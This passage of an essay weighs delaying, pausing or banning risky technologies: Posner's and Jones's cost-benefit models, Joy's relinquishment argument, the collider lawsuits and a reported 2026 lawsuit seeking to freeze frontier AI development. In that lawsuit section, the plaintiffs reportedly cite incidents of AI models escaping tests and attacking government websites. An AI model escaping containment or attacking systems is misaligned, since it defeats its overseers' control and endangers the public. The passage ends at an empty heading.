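In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Posner points out that building an asteroid defense in one year would cost far more than building it in ten, because the government would have to pull workers and equipment off other projects. Safeguards against a new technology are probably also cheaper to build gradually, and slowing the technology allows more time to build them. But an abrupt halt is itself a hurried and expensive precaution, because it leaves laboratories idle and staff without work. This argument favors a gradual slowdown that starts early.

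Posner illustrates his argument about learning with an example. Suppose global warming has a 70 per cent chance of causing a loss of $1 trillion (in today's money) in twenty years, and a 30 per cent chance of causing none. Controls that cost $500 billion today would prevent the loss, and they look worthwhile because the expected loss is $700 billion. But suppose scientists will know in ten years whether the loss is coming, and controls would still work then. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, spending $500 billion in ten years costs about $372 billion in today's money, and there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody will have to spend it. The expected cost of waiting is therefore about $260 billion, roughly half the cost of acting now. Posner gives $297.5 billion because he discounted by too little.

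This example supports delaying a precaution, but Posner did not think it settled the matter even for climate change, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. People may be unable to undo the building of a self-replicating machine or a superintelligence, so the same reasoning supports delaying the technology.

In a hypothetical case, a technology is worth $1 trillion if it is safe, but has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and causing a loss of $5 trillion. Building it now has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 trillion − 0.1 × $5 trillion, or $0.4 trillion. If ten years of research would show for certain whether it is safe, waiting and building it only if it is safe would be worth 0.9 × $1 trillion, discounted for ten years, or about $0.67 trillion. But if the research shows nothing, waiting only postpones the same gamble and reduces its value to about $0.3 trillion.

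The argument for delay depends on what people can learn in the meantime. Physicists improved the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider by studying white dwarfs, without running the machine. Ball doubts that anyone can do the same for a superintelligence, while supporters of a pause think researchers could learn a great deal from existing AI systems.

### Joy's case for giving technologies up

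Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went much further than Posner in an essay for Wired in April 2000. Joy had read Drexler's first book in the 1980s and found its vision of abundance calming. Then, in 1999, a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that computers might match the human brain by about 2030, and that he might be helping to build tools that would replace humans.

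Joy considered space colonization and defensive shields before settling on relinquishment, which for him meant deciding not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue certain kinds of knowledge. Colonizing space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them. Shields, such as the artificial immune system that Drexler had proposed against runaway replicators, might malfunction and attack the living world. Joy thought they would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. Like Posner, he doubted that people needed much more wealth, though he drew on Thoreau and the Dalai Lama rather than on economics.

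Joy wanted people to decide early because of what had happened with the atomic bomb. Physicists began the work because they feared Hitler would get a bomb first. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them suggested stopping, but the first test was only weeks away and the project continued. Joy blamed the project's momentum, and he expected the profits from the new technologies to create even more momentum.

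Joy's model for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to the international ban of 1972. The United States reasoned that such weapons were very hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would eventually help its enemies. This is one of his better arguments, because it appeals to a country's own interest and does not require it to trust anybody else.

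In *Wait a Nano-Second…* (2000), Glenn Reynolds, a law professor, and Dave Kopel, a researcher at a free-market think tank, used the same example against him. They pointed out that both superpowers had given biological weapons a low priority before the treaty. Afterwards, the Soviet Union secretly set up a huge new organization to develop them and stockpiled smallpox bred to be more lethal. Cheating now offered the Soviets a decisive advantage, because the Americans would probably keep their promise. Reynolds and Kopel expected a ban on nanotechnology to tempt outlaws in the same way. Reynolds later added that a ban that stopped all but a few secret projects might be worse than none, since rogue states would have the technology and nobody else would have a defense.

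The Soviet program shows that a government can sign a ban and break it on an enormous scale. Whether the ban made the world more dangerous is unclear, because nobody knows what two open programs would have produced by the 1980s. Reynolds and Kopel also note that nobody used the weapons, and attribute this to politics and culture.

The sociologist James Hughes takes Joy's fears more seriously. He agrees that the threats are real and call for dramatic action, but he thinks governments will never ban technologies with so many good uses. A complete ban on work with smallpox or anthrax would also stop research on vaccines against them. He instead favors strict international regulation and public money for protective technology.

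### What people would give up

People judging a new technology tend to notice its dangers and overlook the dangers of doing without it. Sunstein (2003) describes this as looking through a narrow "viewscreen". The most obvious loss is the lives that better medicine would have saved. Hughes thinks that research on aging might save billions of people this century, and another reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calls relinquishment "ethically appalling". Joy accepted that relinquishment would have victims, and in 2001 he suggested that scientists might have to stop manipulating genes even if a new therapy could save a child from incurable cancer.

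About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. In a population of eight billion, a 0.075 per cent chance of extinction, or about 1 in 1,300, gives the same expected number of deaths. On this rough calculation, a year's delay would save lives overall if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than that, even without counting future generations. Counting years of life instead of deaths would strengthen the case for delay, since most people who die are old, unless the technology also made lives much longer. Most estimates of the total risk from AI are far above 1 in 1,300, but the calculation depends on how much of that risk a year's delay would remove, which nobody has measured.

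Slower technology might also leave people less able to deal with earthquakes, new diseases and asteroids. Hughes suggests that giving up technology could, in the long run, threaten human survival more than continuing with it. Asteroids are too rare to support this claim. One large enough to kill nearly everybody hits Earth about once every 50 to 100 million years, so delaying a defence by ten years adds a risk of between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 5 million. Even Ball's invented figure for AI, 0.01 per cent, is at least 500 times higher. Hughes's argument is much stronger for pandemics, which are common enough for a ten-year delay to matter.

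The knowledge lost by slowing research is harder to value. Posner accepted that accelerator research before Brookhaven's had led to useful products. The World Wide Web began at CERN in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information, and nobody who approved CERN's accelerators could have foreseen it. But many kinds of large projects produce unexpected benefits, so such benefits are a reason to fund ambitious research in general, not dangerous research in particular.

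Slowing can also help careless developers. Suppose a careful company has an 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligence before a careless rival does. If the careful company wins, the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, and if the rival wins, it is 10 per cent. The total risk is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6 per cent. If the careful company stops on its own, the risk rises to 10 per cent. If both slow down and use the time to halve their chances of disaster, it falls to 1.8 per cent. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but any company can use it, because each can believe it is the careful one.

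A ban may also drive work into secrecy, which makes accidents more likely and harder to deal with. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. For years the authorities blamed contaminated meat, because admitting the leak would have exposed work that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibited. Small laboratories and some AI research are easy to hide, unlike a collider several kilometers around.

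### Large benefits and a chance of disaster

The Brookhaven collider was a fairly easy case for Posner, who thought the public would lose little if it closed. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes a harder one, in which a technology promises to improve life greatly but civilization might not survive its failure. People must either use it and accept that risk, or reject it and go on living with the problems it might have solved. Baum's historical examples include the first nuclear test and the sending of radio messages, which can't be recalled, to extraterrestrials who might share what they know or might be hostile.

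The dilemma is easier to resolve if a safer technology offers similar benefits. Mirror bacteria could make useful molecules, for example, but chemists have other ways to make them. Baum favors pursuing sustainable design, nuclear fusion and space colonization, which could improve life while reducing other catastrophic risks. Superintelligence is harder to replace, because its supporters expect it to help with almost everything.

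Jones told Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, that AI could be more important than electricity or the internet, but also more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In his slides, he asked what one-time risk people should accept. The simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) covers how long people should keep using AI if each year of use brings both growth and danger.

Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody. People can stop using it at any time, and then both the growth and the danger end. One more year of AI makes everyone 10 per cent richer from then on. It also adds a 1 per cent chance of losing all the years to come. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

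10 per cent > 1 per cent × *v*

Jones starts with *v* at 6, so people should begin using AI. As they get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less. They should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

| How much a second doubling of income adds, compared with the first | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
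|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 40 | 55 times the original | 33 per cent |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times the original | 4 per cent |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times the original | 2 per cent |

In the top row, *v* rises by 1 each time consumption grows about 2.7-fold. Going from 6 to 10 therefore requires four such steps, a 55-fold increase in consumption, which takes 40 years at this rate of growth. The chance of surviving 40 years at a yearly risk of 1 per cent is about 67 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, people should not start at all, because 2 × 6 is more than 10.

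Posner's view of wealth fits the lower rows, while later research on happiness is closer to the top one. This fairly technical disagreement about the value of money changes the acceptable risk from 2 per cent to a third. In the lower rows, even unlimited wealth would not justify a large gamble. If a second doubling of wealth adds half as much as the first, unlimited growth could raise the value of a year of life by only about a sixth, so people should refuse any one-time risk above 1 in 7. Better medicine weakens this limit, because an extra year of life does not lose its value as people get richer.

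The model assumes that people can stop easily and all together, and that they learn nothing about the danger over time, although such learning is one of the main reasons to pause. An online extension of the paper, also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, considers how long to pause before using AI. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

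### When going faster is safer

In Jones's model, the danger ends when people stop using AI. But people may already be living with dangerous technology, and stopping progress would not remove it. Reynolds made this point in reply to Joy, in a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*. He argued that dangerous uses of nanotechnology may have the advantage until defenses catch up, and that slowing the whole field could lengthen "the window of vulnerability".

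Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell formally modeled a similar idea in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They assume that each level of technology carries a certain danger per year. Faster progress means fewer years at each level, so it can lower the total risk.

For example, suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage, with a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, before better defenses end the danger. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. If progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years, the chance falls to 22 per cent. Stopping partway through the stage would be the worst choice, because the yearly danger would never end.

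Aschenbrenner and Trammell add that a richer society will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. Posner's argument about wealth supports theirs, because a rich person who gains little from another car loses little by paying for protection instead. The same premise can therefore support slower growth, because the gains are small, or faster growth, because rich people will buy more safety. But a government may not provide the safety people want, and Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that their conclusion can fail if policy is bad enough.

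It can also fail if moving faster raises the yearly risk. In the example, if doubling the pace also doubles the yearly risk to 1 per cent, the total stays at 39 per cent. If hurried engineers skip so many tests that the yearly risk rises to 2 per cent, the total reaches 64 per cent.

The model fits some technologies much better than others. Nuclear arsenals are dangerous every year that they exist, so people gain by reaching a safer world sooner. Any danger from a collider comes from the collisions, so Brookhaven's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would carry the same total risk over twenty years as over ten. Running the machine more slowly would help only if physicists learned something in the extra time. AI has features of both. A more capable system may bring a new danger when a company first runs it, and systems already in use remain open to misuse. Faster progress could shorten people's exposure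 to misuse, but it would also leave less time to test each new system.

### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Joy and his critics mostly argued about whether to slow a whole field. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a more selective approach, differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. It keeps many of the benefits Joy would have given up and could close Reynolds's window of vulnerability sooner.

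Hughes wanted governments to pay for much of the protective work, because companies have little reason to do it. Few customers will buy protection from a disaster that has never happened. He reported that even a multibillion-dollar American program failed to persuade drug companies to make vaccines against biological weapons, since only governments would want them. He also proposed a tax on companies that profit from dangerous technologies, to fund research on safer designs.

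A modest measure now can also make later protection cheaper. In a variation on his climate example, Posner supposes that mild controls costing $100 billion today would speed up innovation and cut the later cost of preventing the loss from $500 billion to $250 billion. With correct discounting, the expected total cost is about $230 billion, compared with $260 billion for waiting. The advantage is small and depends on invented figures, but the example shows how an early measure can be worthwhile even if it does not directly reduce the danger.

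Sotala and Yampolskiy consider regulation among the most promising medium-term responses to the risks of AI, along with confining AI systems and building systems that only answer questions. In the longer term, they favor research on teaching machines human values.

It is hard to know in advance which technologies will protect people. Work meant to protect people can instead add to the danger, as Joy feared nanotechnology shields would. In AI, researchers concerned about safety helped develop a method of training systems on people's judgments of their answers, partly to make the systems follow human wishes. The method also made chatbots much more useful, and so helped start the commercial race that many of those researchers feared.

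People can also fail to recognize a protective technology. Monsanto once considered selling genetically modified seeds that would grow into sterile plants, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. Environmentalists condemned the plan, but Hughes argues that sterile plants were the best way to stop modified genes from spreading.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the conflict between knowing enough about a technology and still being able to control it. Differential development faces this conflict twice, because governments have to judge the danger of one technology and the protective value of another while both are still new. The safest choices are probably protections with many uses that would be hard to turn into weapons, such as the protective equipment and wastewater monitoring in Shulman and Thornley's plan. Nobody has found an equally clear example for superintelligence,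 since understanding better how AI systems work may also help companies make them more capable.

### What people have asked for AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to agree on safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. A week later Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that six months was far too short and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

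In October 2025 the institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, which had a stated length, the ban would last until those conditions were met. It is also more selective, because companies could keep developing other kinds of AI. But someone would have to recognize which systems might become superintelligent before a company finishes them.

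Two months later Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national moratorium on new data centers, partly to give democracy time to catch up. Data centers are much easier to identify than a superintelligence, but the moratorium would slow medical research as well as the development of dangerous systems.

Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence had helped to make the danger widely known, gave more weight to the harm of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive today, most of whom will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He finds that, for them, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Like the result in Jones's slides, this conclusion depends on leaving out whether humanity continues.

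The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths. This argument about delayed medicine is a good one if the danger is small, as he believes. Other opponents of a pause fear that American companies would stop while Chinese companies continued. That is a serious objection to a pause in one country, but the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement called for everybody to stop, so its force against them depends on whether anyone could enforce a halt.

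The AI researcher Nora Belrose objected in 2023 that a pause might make AI less safe even if everybody obeyed it. Safety researchers learn by working with the most capable models, and during a pause they would have no new ones to study. Chips would keep improving, so when the pause ended, companies could train much more powerful systems at once, skipping the intermediate models in which people might have noticed a problem. Governments could reduce this jump by also limiting chips or by lifting the restrictions gradually, though either would make the pause more expensive.

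Since the 2023 letter, companies have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and none had caused a global catastrophe by late 2026. This is evidence against the prediction that the very next models would cause disaster, but much weaker evidence about the risk from a superintelligence. A six-month pause would also delay more progress now, because at the rate METR measured in 2026, the length of task that AI systems can complete more than triples in that time.

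Bostrom's plan would pause development close to the most dangerous step, when researchers would have the most relevant system to study. But that is also when the company that owned the system would be closest to the company's reward, as the bomb physicists were to theirs in the summer of 1945.

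## Who could order a halt

A company close to finishing a superintelligence would have strong reasons to continue, so a pause would probably require someone outside the company with the power to order it. The same problem arose earlier with colliders, when John Marburger, who could have kept Brookhaven's collider switched off, also ran the laboratory that had built it.

### Posner's board and its critics

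Posner wanted institutions that would not depend on the judgment of the people running the experiment. In his fourth chapter he proposed a center to study and compare catastrophic risks, and a federal board to review research projects in fields such as high-energy physics, with the power to forbid any it thought posed an undue risk to human survival. For dangers that cross borders, he considered international bodies, including an environmental protection agency and an agency to police biological weapons. He also wanted law schools to produce many more graduates with a basic knowledge of mathematics, statistics and at least one science, since lawyers and judges would have to apply the rules.

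The American government has begun work similar to the center's. A 2022 law requires it to assess global catastrophic risks every ten years, and the research institute RAND wrote the first assessment in 2024. The assessment covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI, but not colliders or nanotechnology. Congress has never created the board. Johnson's 2016 article on science agencies points out that American law largely lets an agency decide whether the risk of its own experiments is acceptable.

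Rosen objects that experts should not settle disputes over values, and his objection is strongest against the word "undue". Physicists can estimate the chance of a disaster, but they have no special authority on how large a chance of extinction the public should accept for the sake of knowledge. Posner answers that even arbitrary figures help politicians reason. This is a good defense of the center, which would only inform people, but a weaker defense of a board that could impose bans.

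Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment. Legislators could then set the limit, and the board would only have to judge whether a project met it. Agreeing on the limit would still be hard, since Kent's own figure was far stricter than the bounds that had satisfied the Brookhaven panel.

J. H. Huebert, who wrote the Mises Daily review, objects that Posner's remedies enlarge the state. At Brookhaven, a federal board would have been judging a federal project, so it would not have been very independent. A government worried about colliders can also stop funding them, which makes the state smaller. But this doesn't help with AI, because private companies fund most of the work. Posner treats freedom as one interest among several, but that doesn't address the practical worry that an agency may approve whatever its government already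 wants.

### The collider cases

People who feared colliders had no board to appeal to, so they went to court. Walter Wagner, the *Scientific American* reader whose letter had started the alarm, sued in 1999 and 2000 to stop the Brookhaven collider. A federal court dismissed the case in 2001 without a trial on the strangelet question.

In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii, without a lawyer, to stop the Large Hadron Collider. Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, says that they named CERN as a defendant but concentrated on the American bodies that had helped with the project, including the Department of Energy. Their main claim was under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental study before any "major federal action" that significantly affects the environment.

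Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September. She found that the American contribution of about $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, did not make the collider a major federal action, so the court had no jurisdiction. As Cuniberti notes, she did not have to decide whether the feared injury was too hypothetical to support a lawsuit. She took the plaintiffs' worry seriously, writing that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". Even a victory for the plaintiffs would only have delayed the American contribution while officials wrote the study.

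An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010 for a different reason, Wagner's lack of standing. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must face a credible injury that the defendant caused and the court can prevent. The judges considered the injury speculative. They added that the United States was only an observer on CERN's council and did not control the machine, so the lack of an American study could not cause the Earth's destruction.

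CERN is very hard to sue. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from legal process and protect its buildings and archives from interference. In return, CERN must offer some way to settle disputes, such as arbitration, but it largely controls the form. Johnson argued that the immunity did not extend to the United States, and that Illinois courts could hear a case because Fermilab, near Chicago, was due to handle about an eighth of the collider's data. Nobody tested the argument, and an Illinois judge would in any case have struggled to enforce an order against a machine under the Swiss-French border.

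In Europe, opponents also asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order in August 2008. The court refused in a short email that gave no reasons.

The fullest judicial discussion came from Germany. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometers from the collider, could not sue CERN because of its immunity, so she asked the German courts to make the government press CERN to limit collisions to energies that older machines had already used. Two lower courts refused, and in February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take the case.

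The court's order (BVerfG 2010) begins with principles that seem to favor the complainant. The state has a duty to protect life, and the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which that duty begins. If a research project might cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, current scientific knowledge must practically rule that harm out. If such a disaster is a serious possibility that scientists are discussing or cannot fully rule out, a government must stop taking part in the project.

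But the judges left the assessment of the science to the government and said courts would check only whether officials had used the available knowledge and weighed it responsibly. On the evidence before the court, even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most physicists thought the models had been refuted. The court ruled the complaint inadmissible because the woman had not supported it well enough. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), it found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

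The court reasonably asked for a coherent account, since the state would otherwise have to disprove every prediction of disaster. It did not decide for itself who was right about black holes. Its trust in the government's assessment is the weaker part of the decision, because Germany helped to pay for CERN and most of the relevant experts hoped to use the collider.

Winning might not have achieved much either, because Germany was one of twenty member states, each with one vote on CERN's council. The council takes most decisions by simple majority, so the delegates of any eleven members could have halted the collider, and no court had power over all of them.

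### Why the usual legal rules break down

An American court with jurisdiction can stop an activity merely because it is risky, though courts rarely do. *The Black Hole Case* relies on a 1946 dispute in the mountains of Kentucky, where a coal company was removing the pillars of coal that held up the ground above a railway. Experts were evenly divided on whether this was dangerous. The trial judge refused to stop the work, reasoning that a landslide would kill people only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The case shows that a judge may act on a small chance of death, although that rule, taken literally, would also have closed the railway, since trains sometimes kill people.

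Plaintiffs who want to stop a project before trial ask for a preliminary injunction. The hearing can come ten days after the defendant learns of the suit, and the order can last for years. Under one common version of the test, the plaintiffs have to raise "serious questions" and show that they would suffer much more without the order than the defendant would suffer with it. Plaintiffs who claim that a project could destroy the Earth always pass the second part, because halted work and a delayed discovery cannot outweigh that loss. The ruling then depends on whether their questions are serious, and a judge cannot check the physics. John Ellis, a CERN theorist, doubted that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow Giddings and Mangano's paper.

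Judges usually turn to expert witnesses at this point. The Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision tells them how to recognize reliable scientific evidence, and Johnson goes through the criteria to show that each one fails here:

- *Testing.* The only conclusive test of the critics' theory would destroy the court. Years of safe running would not fully confirm the physicists' theory either.
- *Peer review.* A journal published Giddings and Mangano's paper and none published Plaga's. But other physicists had examined Plaga's paper online, which is the kind of scrutiny the Supreme Court valued.
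- *General acceptance.* Nearly all particle physicists accept that the collider is safe, but they are also the people whose work the lawsuit would stop. If they had accepted the critics' theory, nobody would have needed to sue.

Nearly every witness has a stake in whether the collider is judged safe, because its defenders may need it for their careers and its critics believe it might kill them. But Johnson is probably too quick to dismiss general acceptance among physicists. Many of them work in other fields and would gain nothing from hiding a danger to their own families, so their agreement is still some evidence.

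Johnson finds cost-benefit analysis no more useful. If losing the Earth counts as an infinite loss, the expected loss is zero when the probability is zero but infinite when it is one in a trillion. Giddings and Mangano's conclusion that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever" could fairly be read as either probability.

A cost-benefit analysis that puts a finite price on human extinction can produce almost any answer. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses, valuing the Brookhaven experiments at $350 million a year and each life at $35,000, and turned the collider's loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion. He then valued a year of life at $129,000 and assumed that six billion people would live on Earth until the Sun makes it uninhabitable in five billion years, which put the cost of extinction at about $4 × 10²⁴. At the other extreme, American common law awards nothing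 for death itself, only for such things as the suffering before it and the losses of relatives. By that standard, a disaster that killed everybody at once would cost nothing, because it would leave no relatives.

The final difficulty, raised by Ord and colleagues, is that the chance of a mistake in the safety report may be much larger than the risk the report calculates. Johnson cites their figure that journals have retracted about 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. A judge could use this as a rough error rate, but would still have to guess how likely a disaster is if the report is wrong.

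### Judging the scientists

Johnson proposes four tests judges could use to examine the people and the process behind a safety claim, as courts do every day with other witnesses.

A judge would first ask how settled the underlying theory is. An idea that has survived for decades deserves more trust than one that physicists are still debating. The collider would do poorly on this question because the main argument about black holes had changed twice in nine years.

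Even with a sound theory, scientists can make mistakes in their calculations, assumptions or data, especially in a long argument. For five of the eight white dwarfs in the collider's safety case, the observations came from a single 2007 paper. The astronomers had no reason to expect that anyone would use their measurements to decide whether a machine might destroy the Earth, and they might have taken more care if they had known. Johnson also faults the field for errors of reasoning about risk in both main reports on the Brookhaven collider.

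The third test concerns honest self-deception. People who have spent twenty years on a project find it painful to believe that it is dangerous, and members of a close group may keep quiet about their doubts. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that had damaged the wing. Johnson found some signs of similar pressure in physics. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who criticized the Brookhaven safety reports for lack of candor, thanked several colleagues without naming them, to avoid associating them with his views. Johnson's weaker evidence comes from a talk at CERN, where Ellis asked anyone who believed in stable black holes to raise a hand, and joked that he was holding a laser. The remark may have discouraged dissent, or it may have been only a joke.

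The last problem is ordinary conflict of interest. Among the safety reviewers, Mangano worked at CERN, and Giddings, his co-author on the white-dwarf study, was about to become a visitor there. Johnson points out that a drug company that assessed its own product in this way would cause a scandal.

A court applying these tests has a clear advantage over an outside critic because it can compel people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Kent, for example, could read only what the physicists chose to publish. Johnson thought the collider looked bad on all four tests, but he did not say that a judge should stop it, and he considered a disaster very unlikely.

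The tests measure how far to trust an assurance, not how dangerous the project is. Almost any ambitious experiment relies on new theory, complicated reasoning and experts who want it to succeed, so a judge who issued an injunction whenever a project did badly on the tests would stop a lot of harmless research. Johnson also gives no rule for how badly a project must do. The tests would be more useful for deciding when to order an independent review. A judge could delay the start for six months while physicists with no connection to CERN checked the argument, a short wait for a project that had already taken decades.

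They would also work better with a clear law behind them. Johnson notes that if an international agency had set binding safety standards for accelerators, a court could easily have stopped a machine that broke them. Posner's board would have given plaintiffs something similar. The judge would have had to decide only whether the laboratory had the board's approval, without assessing the risk from black holes.

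### A treaty for three technologies

A national board could not have stopped CERN and could not stop a foreign laboratory from building a self-replicating machine. Wilson argued in 2013 for an international treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, because each might do great good but might also cause a global disaster, and no existing agreement dealt properly with that danger. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits weapons but does not regulate risky research with a peaceful purpose.

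Wilson's treaty would adopt the precautionary principle. A body of experts would monitor scientific developments, and regular reviews would keep the rules up to date. Countries would also have to oversee dangerous experiments, require safeguards in laboratories, place binding duties on scientists, and give the public information and a say in decisions.

A treaty suits the free-rider problem Posner described, because each country gives something up on condition that the others do too. It could also stop researchers from moving to whichever country has the weakest rules. But countries can secretly violate a treaty that has no inspectors, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program.

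Putting the three technologies into one agreement has drawbacks. Few countries want mirror bacteria, so a ban on making them might be fairly easy to negotiate, but AI has great military and commercial value, and arguments over it could hold up the ban for years. Inspectors would also need quite different skills for a gene laboratory and a data center. Governments dealt with a similar problem over the ozone layer by signing a general convention in 1985 and adding a protocol with specific limits two years later. A general treaty on new technologies could likewise have a separate protocol for each, starting with the easiest to negotiate.

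### What there is to switch off

Colliders are the easiest of the three to stop. In 1993 Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas after spending about $2 billion, because the cost kept rising. Physicists could not continue without the money or finish the machine in secret. But the halt applied only to the United States. CERN went ahead with the Large Hadron Collider, and in 2012 physicists there found the Higgs boson, which the Texas machine was meant to look for.

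| Technology | Who does the work | Who could stop it | What inspectors could watch | What would survive a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large collider | One laboratory with public money | The legislature that pays, or CERN's member states | The machine | Knowledge that is useless without another huge machine |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet; the skills are spread over many laboratories | Funders and regulators in each country | A few steps, such as making a mirror genome | Published methods |
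| Self-replicating machine | Nobody yet | Unclear until somebody has a workable design | Unclear | Designs, and perhaps the machines themselves |
| Advanced AI | Competing companies, mostly in the United States and China | Each government, for the companies within its reach | Advanced chips and large data centers | Trained models, which people can copy |

Biologists work in thousands of laboratories, and many need only modest equipment. A funding agency can refuse to pay for a risky experiment, as the American government did from 2014 to 2017 with some research on making viruses more dangerous. That pause did not bind anyone who had private money or worked abroad. The mirror-life scientists therefore sensibly focused on a few difficult steps that every project would have to take.

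AI falls between the two. Training the most capable systems takes so many chips and so much electricity that only a few companies can do it, which makes it easier to find than a small biology laboratory. But these companies have their own money, so a legislature cannot stop them by cutting a budget. Each company fears that its rivals will overtake it, and governments fear the same of one another. A halt to training new models would also leave the existing ones in use. If thieves or the developer had released copies, no government could recall them all.

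The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already lets the European Commission require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market if it breaks the rules. This protects Europeans from a product on sale, but gives the Commission much less control over a system that an American or Chinese company is still training in its own country.

### The San Francisco suit

Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that on 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including the consumer advocacy organization Public Citizen, asked a court in California to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Wagner had wanted a similar order against colliders.

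Their case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the whole community. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs cite both future dangers and recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and attacked government websites. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

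The plaintiffs avoid several problems that ended the collider cases. The companies have no treaty immunity, and most have their headquarters in California. The suit does not depend on a federal environmental law, and federal rules on standing do not bind a state court. California requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice it challenges. A harder problem is that no statute prohibits building a superintelligence, so the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that old, general laws already forbid it.

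By Johnson's tests, the AI companies do worse than CERN in most respects. They have no established theory of how a superintelligence would behave, and their safety evidence goes out of date with each new model. They test their own products while competing with one another, and they have far more money at stake than any physicist had.

CERN's scientists had an interest in calling their machine safe, and they said it was. The nonprofits, by contrast, quote leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX saying that AI could destroy civilization. Courts usually give weight to statements that damage the speaker's own interests. A skeptic might reply that such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is, but they still make it difficult for the companies to argue that the plaintiffs have raised no serious question. The woman in the German case had no comparable statements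 to cite.

The collider plaintiffs had the better case on the remedy. An order to leave the Large Hadron Collider switched off would have been easy to understand and would have removed all the risk from that machine. The judge in San Francisco would have to define a new model, supervise several large companies and decide what research they could still do. Chinese companies could continue, so the order would remove only part of the danger, perhaps a small part. It would also cost far more than a delay in particle physics. A narrower order, such as one requiring an independent safety review before each new training run, would be easier to justify. Even without an order, the plaintiffs may obtain internal documents that show what the companies know about the risk.

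State governments have already asked for narrower orders. Claims Journal reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI, partly to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

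After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. No judge had ordered the pause, and the company decides what counts as enough safeguards and when to resume, so this falls well short of the outside control that the states want.

### The White House accord

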